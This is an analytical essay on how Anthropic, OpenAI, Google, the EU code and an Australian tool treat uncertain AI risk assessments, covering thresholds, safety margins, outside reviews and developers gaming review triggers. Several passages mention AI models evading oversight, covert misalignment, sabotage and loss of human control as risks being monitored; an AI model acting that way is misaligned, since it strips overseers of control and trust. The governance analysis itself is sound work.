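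It is also unclear whether the rule forced the decision. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic says that a model whose status is undetermined *requires* the higher standard, but it also calls the decision proactive and says that the policy *allows* it to err on the side of caution. Opus 4 got the same safeguards on either reading, but because Anthropic was already willing to take the precaution, the case provides little evidence of how the rule would affect a reluctant company.

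Anthropic also decided what the stricter tier required. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, the company narrowed the security standard. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable for this threat, but a developer that writes its own tiers can make the stricter one easier to meet just before it applies.

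Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. A blog post for security professionals, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously overlooked. When a company adopts a precaution because it can't measure a risk, the precaution also needs scrutiny, since the company may be just as unsure whether the precaution works.

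### The zone of ambiguity

The 2025 announcement left open the possibility that more testing would settle whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. By February 2026, testing had not settled this kind of question for Anthropic's newer models either. Some had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company was still quite unsure whether they had passed it. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example.

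Anthropic's models now passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing these tests was not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that dangerous models always pass a quick test. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 53%. If new models know more biology and 90% of harmless ones pass, a pass raises the chance only to 11%. Failing the test would still prove that a model was harmless, but few models would fail. The test was useful for clearing weaker models but stopped being useful when models' general knowledge improved.

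Anthropic looked for better evidence, partly by supporting an extensive laboratory trial. The results remained ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended, which made the evidence much less useful.

The uncertainty that triggered the safeguards therefore outlasted the model that first raised it, as did the safeguards. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Nobody has shown whether Opus 4 needed them.

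Anthropic had also hoped to use its thresholds to persuade other developers and governments to act. When a model reached one, the company would apply safeguards itself and present its evidence to them. The persuasion worked less well than the precaution. In Anthropic's words, "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry.

The reason seems to be that only Anthropic had accepted the burden of proof. It had agreed in advance that doubt about its own models would count against them, while governments and competing developers had made no such agreement. To them, "we can't rule out that this model is dangerous" meant only that nobody had found the danger. A linked rule can help the company that wrote it decide what to do when the evidence is weak, but it doesn't make that evidence more convincing to anyone else.

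This is a problem for a voluntary rule in one company more than for linked designs in general. A law could place the burden of proof on every developer at once, so no company would have to persuade its competitors one model at a time. Anthropic's efforts did have some influence, as other developers adopted broadly similar frameworks and some built comparable filters against biological misuse. Anthropic also blames a political shift toward competitiveness and growth, so it is hard to say how much more a clearer finding would have achieved.

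The ASL-3 safeguards had been manageable, but Anthropic expected that some safeguards for higher tiers would be impossible for one company to put in place. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which describes its highest security standard for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible."

If the policy had kept its trigger, Anthropic would have had three options for a model in the zone of ambiguity at that level: prove that the model was safe enough, which the tests didn't allow, apply safeguards that didn't exist, or stop. The precautionary trigger was tolerable at ASL-3 because the stricter tier imposed little burden. At higher tiers, the same trigger would have effectively committed Anthropic to halting on the basis of doubt.

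### What replaced the trigger

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, lists Anthropic's own plans for each threshold in one column and its recommendations for all developers in another. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI development moves.

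The recommendations still place the burden of proof on developers, who should make "a strong argument" that their models will not, for example, make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer that can't tell how dangerous its model is can't make such an argument, so low confidence still counts against the model. The threshold for misaligned AI goes further. It applies once it is *plausible* that heavily used AI systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, and the safety argument has to become more thorough as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Anthropic therefore still advocates linking scrutiny to uncertainty, but mostly as a rule for all developers.

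Anthropic does bind itself in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay development or release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, it will match their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary. Both commitments require confidence about competitors, so they weaken when Anthropic is unsure, even though uncertainty about a model used to strengthen its obligations.

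| Version | What low confidence in a model's safety does |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A fixed sixfold buffer allows for error in the tests |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Stronger safeguards apply unless Anthropic shows that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Nothing automatic at Anthropic; the burden of proof becomes a recommendation to the industry |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, and doubt alone does not require an outside review |

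Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its own models every three to six months, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risks are acceptable. These reports bring the company closer to the separate design. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case about misaligned models into claims and gives a likelihood for each. For instance, it rates severe hidden misalignment across a model's behavior "very unlikely" and mitigation of the resulting harm only "somewhat likely." It also lists limitations, including the possibility that the models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. The report shows how sure Anthropic is, but no particular degree of doubt triggers any action.

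Version 3.4 requires outside review only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out too much for a reader to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The second condition makes sense because someone should check an argument that the public can't see. But neither condition depends on how sure the company is.

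Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 45% chance that a model crosses the threshold. The rule doesn't require a review, because Anthropic hasn't concluded that the model crosses it. But a second opinion is most useful when a decision is this close, as the calculations for System B showed. The rule would require a review of a heavily redacted report on a model that everyone agreed was far past the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can partly fill this gap, because since April 2026 it has had the power to request a review at any time.

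Anthropic has also gone beyond what the rule requires. METR, an evaluation organization, reviewed part of the company's first Risk Report, from February 2026, although no model had yet made a review compulsory. In that report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from the automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A company can estimate that a model is far below a threshold but have only a weak argument for that estimate, and a rule that requires review only when the company concludes otherwise would miss such a case.

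### Was it right to drop the commitment?

Critics object mainly to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz argues that many people relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. He says the new policy's basic principle is flexibility, and he thinks its exact wording matters less than it would in a binding document. The timing supports the criticism. A precautionary commitment matters most when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before reaching the levels at which it expected that to happen.

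One defense comes from the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. The first original goal it lists is to create pressure inside companies to work urgently on reducing risk. By that measure, a policy should set targets that are difficult but possible. A commitment that no company can meet alone does little to direct the work. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure only by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance would be easy.

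GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, takes a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also values the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about itself. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. In its view, whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors respond.

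Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to doubt the reports' value. The August report disclosed a good deal that Anthropic didn't have to reveal, some of it alarming. Such candor isn't a substitute for a commitment, but it shows the company's doubts to people who might act on them.

Anthropic gives two explanations for the rewrite, and both fit the facts. The trigger may have been unworkable because the uncertainty never went away, or a single company may have been unable to sustain a burdensome rule that its competitors didn't share. The second seems to have mattered more, since Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, where the uncertainty was just as persistent but the burden was manageable.

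### An estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

The revised policy soon faced a close case too, over the automation of AI research. Anthropic treats such automation as dangerous because it could make AI improve faster than people can manage. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. To conclude that progress has accelerated enough, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the previous rate, find it plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and think further acceleration likely if the trend continues.

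Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Under this definition, Anthropic has to expect the doubling but only has to find it plausible that AI caused it. Requiring less confidence about the cause favors caution, because it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effects of more staff and more computers. Anthropic also revised the definition as progress approached the threshold, in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision excluded cases in which AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic reasoned that progress in such cases might continue at the same pace, and it conceded that the threshold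 had been difficult to put into practice.

In the public version of the August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean an improvement of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times at a factor of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

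In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning about the pace of research, which can become fast before any model is very dangerous. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

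A separate design would have used that best guess, so the threshold would not have applied in July. Under the old wording it would have applied, because nobody could say that an estimate of 1.97 was sufficiently far below 2.

METR published a second study on the same day, of how things stood in the fall, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. In the policy's example, that range would mean an improvement of between 17-fold and more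 than 700-fold in a year. Given this estimate, the chance of being above the threshold is roughly even.

Part of the doubt was about how to read the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly unsure. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so the public got METR's conclusion but little means of checking it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further than METR and interpreted the report as showing that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version.

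Anthropic changed its own position within two weeks. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner traces the wording through successive filings and the report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past noticed such an acceleration only afterward |
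| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The safety finding appeared in a prospectus. *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing from Ghosts in the Machine, relays TechCrunch's warning that such a filing is both disclosure and marketing. A company has a legal reason to tell investors about risks and a commercial reason to make its research sound as if it is speeding up. But METR's independent estimate was close to the company's, so marketing probably doesn't explain the whole change.

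The words "or expect" made the November 10 decision possible. Measurements of AI progress describe research already done, so a company that waited for them to confirm a doubling would learn of it late. Anthropic instead acted on a forecast, which may be the most precautionary feature of the new rule. Unlike the old trigger, the new rule requires a positive judgment that the doubling is coming. The forecast is also difficult for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it, and that forecasts of future models' performance were among the material METR couldn't share.

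Meeting the threshold did not trigger a fixed set of safeguards. The policy lists the company's plans for that point, such as ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development and more systematic tests of its models' behavior. It lists the stronger measures, including security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, as recommendations for the industry. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. According to the November 2 filing, it might also rewrite the policy again. Version 3.4 was still the latest when Cotra quoted it on November 6.

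The decision may not even make an outside review compulsory. That rule applies to a Risk Report covering a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, but the company's finding was about its overall progress, and it said that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed. It called its assessment of Mythos 5.2 "uncertain". A similar admission about Opus 4 was enough to bring in a higher tier of safeguards in May 2025, but this one had no automatic effect in November 2026.

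## How do governments and other developers handle a low-confidence assessment?

Anthropic has had to decide what to do about a model it can't judge, and OpenAI, Google, the European Union and the Australian government all have rules relevant to the same problem. Depending on the rule, doubt can widen a safety margin, count as crossing a threshold, raise a risk rating or have no effect.

### Margins that allow for doubt

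The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks and loss of human control, from their most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can show that it does so. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

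One of the chapter's opening principles is that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which on its own would amount to the separate design. But another is the precautionary principle, for risks that scientists don't yet have the data to assess completely. Its only stated consequence is that companies should project current trends forward when they identify risks. Companies should also use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out a risk, so doubt is a reason to use better tests.

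A company that signs the code divides most risks into tiers according to what a model can do, then decides whether the risk is acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model might improve after the assessment, the assessment might be wrong, or someone might get around the safeguards. For errors in the assessment, Samwald and colleagues mention the "historical accuracy of similar assessments," which is close to asking for the assessors' calibration record.

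Suppose a company scores its models from 0 to 100, and a dangerous tier starts at 60. When the company rechecked its earlier assessments with better methods, it found that the scores had been too low by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors follow a bell curve, a margin that covers 95% of them is 6 + 1.645 × 5, or about 14 points, so the company should treat any model that scores above 46 as possibly dangerous. If those figures came from only three earlier assessments, the company would need a margin of about 23 points for the same coverage, because it would know much less about its errors.

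The code contains no such formula. It requires only that the margin be "appropriate," and each company chooses its own. The company must justify its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that checks compliance, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is a linked design, but its strength depends on what companies propose and what the AI Office accepts.

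The code also places the burden of proof on the company, which may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it can't determine this, including because of unresolved doubt, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Anthropic once accepted a similar burden, but the code applies it to every company that signs.

### When outsiders have to evaluate a model

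The code also requires companies to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can avoid this only if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

Samwald and colleagues list three conditions a new model must meet to count as similarly safe to an older one. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. If the company lacks information about the older model, or its measurements are imprecise, it must add "a sufficiently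 wide safety margin" to the comparison.

That margin could matter a great deal. Suppose the older model scored 72 on a benchmark and the new one scores 71, each with a standard error of 2 points. The new model looks slightly weaker, but there is a 36% chance that it is actually stronger. For that chance to fall to 5%, the new model would have to score about 67 or less. A company with a more precise benchmark could claim the exemption at a higher score. Poor measurement therefore leads to outside evaluation even if the best estimate is that the new model is no more dangerous. This is the investigation form of the linked design.

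Two exemptions from outside evaluation have weaknesses. A model that was on the market before the code appeared can serve as the safe reference without having been through the full assessment. The company must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but it doesn't have to show that they are acceptable. A company could therefore use a poorly tested older model to avoid outside evaluation of a new one. The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator has a similar flaw, because qualified evaluators are probably scarcest for new kinds of risk, which companies also understand least.

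OpenAI and Google leave more to their own judgment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for outside testing if the company thinks a release warrants it and the testing is available and feasible. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for external experts "as needed." Neither document requires an outside opinion when the company is unsure of its own assessment.

### Doubt that counts as a crossing

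OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds. A model with *High* capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model with *Critical* capability creates an unprecedented route to severe harm. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

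OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for "deep dive" research, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or a laboratory study. The last option is another example of the investigation form. Company executives make the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI also commits to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

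In practice, OpenAI has gone further. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached," even without direct evidence. In July 2025, for example, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. This is the stricter-tier form, but OpenAI says it has taken this approach "out of an abundance of caution" and doesn't promise to do so every time.

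The tests make this kind of doubt likely. OpenAI points out that some evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that a model can pass them without having crossed it. A high score on these evaluations therefore leaves the question open. OpenAI also treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to draw out those abilities.

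On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability, its highest threshold, in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its announcement on a few days of preliminary tests and on expert assessments.

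OpenAI responded by tightening security around Astra, monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and arranging for government agencies and AI safety organizations to test it. But it did not fully treat Astra as a Critical model, although it had applied its High requirements in full when it was unsure whether the High threshold had been reached. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements.

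OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. The company estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. It had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. These measures can't all be attributed to doubt about Astra, because OpenAI was also responding to the breach of Hugging Face's systems, which did not involve Astra.

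On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The doubt had lasted 25 days, and OpenAI later judged that the precautions had been necessary throughout. Anthropic's doubts about biology, in contrast, outlasted the model that raised them. The subject may explain the difference. Testers can have a model attack software in a closed environment and see whether the attack works, but finding out whether a model helps people in a laboratory takes months. Safeguards that apply until a question is settled are much easier to accept if settling it takes only a few weeks.

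A single case can't show how often precautionary findings turn out to be right. OpenAI's earlier High classifications would be a better sample, but checking whether they were right would require a later, clearer finding on each model.

### A buffer is not a confidence trigger

Google's framework relies mainly on a buffer. It defines *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. Each level has a lower *alert threshold*, meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before Google next assesses it. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework, it likewise aimed to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. The post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* reports that the first version set the buffer at six times the effective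 compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. The current version gives no figure. Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold buffer.

A buffer and a confidence trigger both lead to action before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous, but they apply to different systems. Suppose the dangerous level on some scale is 100 and the alert threshold is 80. The confidence trigger applies if the experts' 90% range includes 100.

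| System | Best estimate | 90% range | Caught by the buffer? | Caught by the confidence trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 70 | 65 to 75 | No | No |
| F | 70 | 30 to 110 | No | Yes |
| G | 85 | 80 to 90 | Yes | No |

If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, F has an 11% chance of already being above 100, and G's chance is less than one in a million. The buffer covers only G, which makes sense if the worry is growth. If every system gains 20 points before the next assessment, G will be well above 100 and E will still be at 90. But the buffer does not cover F, which is the most likely of the three to be dangerous today.

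A buffer can replace a confidence trigger if the tests are about equally accurate for every model. With a 20-point buffer below a threshold of 100, a system that scores just under 80 has about a 5% chance of being above 100 if the standard error is 12 points, but a 16% chance if the standard error is 20 points. The buffers that Caputo and colleagues propose would avoid this problem because they grow with the possible measurement error.

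Google can adjust its alert thresholds, mainly in response to the pace of progress. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and decides how to respond. If the model is still far from that level and its risks remain acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable after a false alarm, but it also lets the company change the threshold that triggers its own review. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version of the framework an improvement overall but criticizes its continued reliance on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

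If the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the framework's levels, Google considers its risk acceptable for release. That rule doesn't depend on how sure the assessors are. Google does allow for one source of error. People who want to misuse a model may work harder to bring out its dangerous abilities than Google's testers did, so Google calls for conservative tests of those abilities. For the danger that AI speeds up AI research, Google can also look at its own progress, because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does.

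Doubt has a larger role in one of the framework's lower thresholds. A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further precautions, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control." Google then reviews the risk periodically, and adds safeguards to its own use of the model only if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. It may accept the risk if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

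### A low rating with little behind it

The Australian government's AI impact assessment tool covers much more ordinary systems. Before an agency adopts an AI system, an official rates several kinds of risk in a short threshold assessment. If every rating is low, the official may recommend going ahead without a full assessment, according to *Threshold assessment outcome*, a page of the tool. If any rating is medium or higher, the agency must complete a full assessment, change the project until every rating is low, or drop it. A second official reviews the recommendation.

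This looks like a clear example of a separate design, because the rating alone determines what happens next. Suppose an official thinks a chatbot's risk of discriminating against some users is probably low, but sees a 30% chance that it is medium and a 10% chance that it is high. The most likely rating is low, so the chatbot needs no full assessment. System B would have the same problem if an official rated it by its most likely accident rate.

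The second official provides some protection, because they have to confirm that the supporting analysis is satisfactory and could refuse to accept a poorly supported low rating. But the page doesn't specify how much doubt is too much.

*Threshold assessment*, the guidance for an earlier, pilot version of the tool, closed the gap differently. It told officials to be clear about any uncertainties that affected their ratings and, if they were uncertain or disagreed about a rating, to "err on the side of caution and choose the higher rating." Under that instruction, the official would rate the chatbot's risk at least medium, and the full assessment would follow. The guidance therefore applied a linked rule when officials chose a rating, although the rule for what happened after the rating took no account of confidence.

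The higher rating mainly leads to scrutiny, since the agency can go ahead with the full assessment without adding safeguards first. That makes the instruction easier to defend than one that imposed restrictions at once. One drawback is that a "medium" an official is sure of looks the same as a "low" the official doubts, much as a toxicologist's final safe dose doesn't show how much of its margin is for missing data. The guidance partly addresses this by asking for a short written explanation of each rating.

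The other drawback is that doubts add up across categories. Suppose a system's risk is actually low in each of eight categories, and an official has a 10% chance of being unsure about each one. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one rating goes up to medium is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so more than half of such systems would need a full assessment. An agency could reduce this burden by having the official first look into the doubtful category alone.

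### When the error bars are too large

All these rules assume that assessors can produce an estimate worth comparing with a threshold. For its 2025 work on risk tiers, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, who doubted that this was always possible. Caputo and colleagues report that the group preferred numerical estimates of likelihood and severity where they can be made, as in nuclear safety and aviation. But for some AI risks, such estimates have "unacceptably large error bars," so the group advised assessors to model scenarios systematically instead.

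In a scenario-based system, assessors choose representative ways that things could go wrong. The complete scenario defines the highest tier, and partial versions of the harm define the lower ones. For loss of control, a lower tier might be an AI agent that evades monitoring in a test, and the highest might be one that nobody can stop. Where even scenarios are impractical, Caputo and colleagues use tiers based on what a model can do instead.

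Cybersecurity is the best candidate for numerical risk estimates. Organizations already report many cyber incidents, and minor AI-enabled attacks on weak systems will probably come before major attacks on strong ones, so analysts can correct their estimates as incidents occur. Severity is much harder to estimate for loss of control because the possible outcomes vary so widely. Damage to fundamental rights may never be measurable on a numerical scale.

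Under this advice, low confidence changes the method of assessment, not the amount of scrutiny or the safeguards. This avoids comparing an almost meaningless number with a precise threshold, and it gives assessors something they can observe. Uncertainty remains, because someone still has to judge which scenarios are plausible and how much of each has come true, and the list will omit any harm that nobody thought of. The group also didn't specify how large an error bar must be to be unacceptable, so a developer could choose whichever method gave the milder result.

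The EU code lets a company report a risk from the start as either a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate," so the company doesn't have to switch from one to the other. This is practical, but the AI Office can't tell from a single word how uncertain the estimate is.

The Oxford group thought that governments and the public should decide how much risk society accepts, and that companies should not. Under the current rules, the company or agency responsible for a system usually also decides how much doubt is acceptable:

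| Rule | What triggers scrutiny | What low confidence changes | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: acceptable risk | Every new model; another round if the company can't determine that the risk is acceptable | Widens the safety margin, by an amount the code doesn't fix | The company, which reports to the AI Office |
| EU code: outside evaluation | Any model not shown to be similarly safe to an earlier one | Makes the exemption harder to claim | The company, which reports to the AI Office |
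| OpenAI | Test results that leave the Safety Advisory Group needing more evidence | Leads to more research; in practice, may also count as crossing the threshold | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and executives decide |
| Google | A model reaches an alert threshold | Nothing automatic, except at the threshold for evading oversight | The company |
| Australian tool | Any rating of medium or higher | Under the pilot guidance, raises the rating | One official rates and another approves |
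| Oxford proposal | Set points in a system's development and use | Replaces numbers with scenarios, and enlarges the buffer | Not settled; the group wanted more independent oversight |

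## Which rule finds more dangerous systems for the same review effort, and can it be gamed?

Under most current rules, the organization that wants to proceed also assesses its own uncertainty. It may misjudge that uncertainty or have a reason to understate it. Reviewing a system more closely because its risk is uncertain also takes time that reviewers could spend on other systems.

### A hundred invented systems

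In an invented example, 10 of 100 AI systems are dangerous. Under the separate design, reviewers examine the 15 systems whose best estimates reach the threshold. Six of those are dangerous, so the other four dangerous systems go unreviewed.

A linked design adds reviews of the 15 systems with the widest ranges among the other 85. If experts give wider ranges when their estimates are further off, these reviews might catch three of the four dangerous systems among those 85, or one for every 5 reviews. If width is only noise, they do no better than a random draw and catch 0.7 on average (15 × 4/85), or one for about every 21 reviews. The extra reviews are worthwhile only if missing a dangerous system is worse than doing the number of reviews needed to find it.

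Real experts probably fall in between. The average correlation of 0.38 in the ransomware study suggests some link between width and error, although the study compared experts with their colleagues, not with the truth. If the 15 reviews caught 1.5 dangerous systems, they would break even when catching one dangerous system was worth 10 reviews.

So far, the linked design has had twice as many reviews as the separate one. A regulator with time for 30 reviews could instead keep the separate design and lower its threshold. Suppose the next 15 systems by best estimate include two of the four dangerous ones. If reviewers have no extra time, they can examine 30 systems only by spending half as long on each. If a full-length review detects 90% of dangerous systems, 15 full-length reviews find 5.4 on average. The last column shows the detection rate needed to match that result.

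| How reviewers choose systems | Systems reviewed | Dangerous systems among them | Detection rate needed to find 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest best estimates | 15 | 6 | 90% |
| Best estimates, lower threshold | 30 | 8 | 68% |
| Linked design, width tracks error | 30 | 9 | 60% |
| Linked design, width is noise | 30 | 6.7 | 81% |

For the same review effort, the linked design does best if width tracks error and half-length reviews still catch more than 60% of dangerous systems. If width is unrelated to error, or even if it is informative enough to catch 1.5 of the four, lowering the threshold is a better use of review time.

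Actual reviews take substantial work, but little compared with the harm a catastrophe would do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's fall assessment of Anthropic occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, and included about fifteen interviews. If a review takes that much work, the break-even harm from missing a system is equivalent to about 2.6 person-years of work if width tracks error and 11 if width is noise. The harm from missing a system that could cause a serious catastrophe would easily exceed both.

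That argument can also justify reviewing every system, which weakens it as a case for the linked design. If range width is noise and missing a dangerous system is worse than doing 21 reviews, reviewing all 85 systems is worthwhile too, and the ranges play no role in choosing them. If width tracks error, the 70 systems with narrower ranges contain one dangerous system, so reviewing them is worthwhile only if missing it is worse than doing 70 reviews. A confidence trigger is therefore most useful when widths are informative and either the stakes are moderate or reviewers are scarce.

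### When developers know what brings a review

Everything above assumes that developers report their ranges honestly. A developer that knows a wide range will trigger a review can report a narrow one instead. If all such developers do this, the 15 extra reviews don't happen and reviewers again examine only six dangerous systems.

Gaming can be worse when only some developers do it than when all do. Developers with real grounds for worry have the most to gain from appearing certain. If only the three developers with dangerous systems narrow their ranges, reviewers conduct 12 reviews of safe systems and find no dangerous ones. Regulators may also believe they have dealt with the uncertain cases.

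A developer could narrow its reported range without lying by choosing which results to publish. Bot Mutiny reports that the main analysis in METR's assessment put the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR published both ranges. A developer that published only the 95% interval, which is 1.3 wide, would avoid a rule that required review for any range wider than 1.5.

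Doubt stated in a private document can also be missing from the public version. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's August Risk Report for this, because the public version was more confident about the pace of research than the version METR read. Anthropic's rules attached no consequence to that doubt, so the difference isn't evidence that the company was avoiding a review. But a rule that required more scrutiny when a company expressed doubt would give it a motive to leave the doubt out.

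Banks have such a motive when they report their trading risk. Large banks calculate a *value at risk*, the trading loss that they should exceed on only one day in 100. Regulators use this figure to decide how much capital each bank must hold, so a bank that reports a smaller figure needs less capital. To discourage understatement, regulators count the days on which losses exceed the reported figure and raise the capital requirement by up to a third for a bank with too many.

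*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly reports by large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. It found that banks understated their risk most when capital was hardest to raise, although their average record looked well calibrated. They averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, when accurate figures would produce 0.63. But a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, and the effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress.

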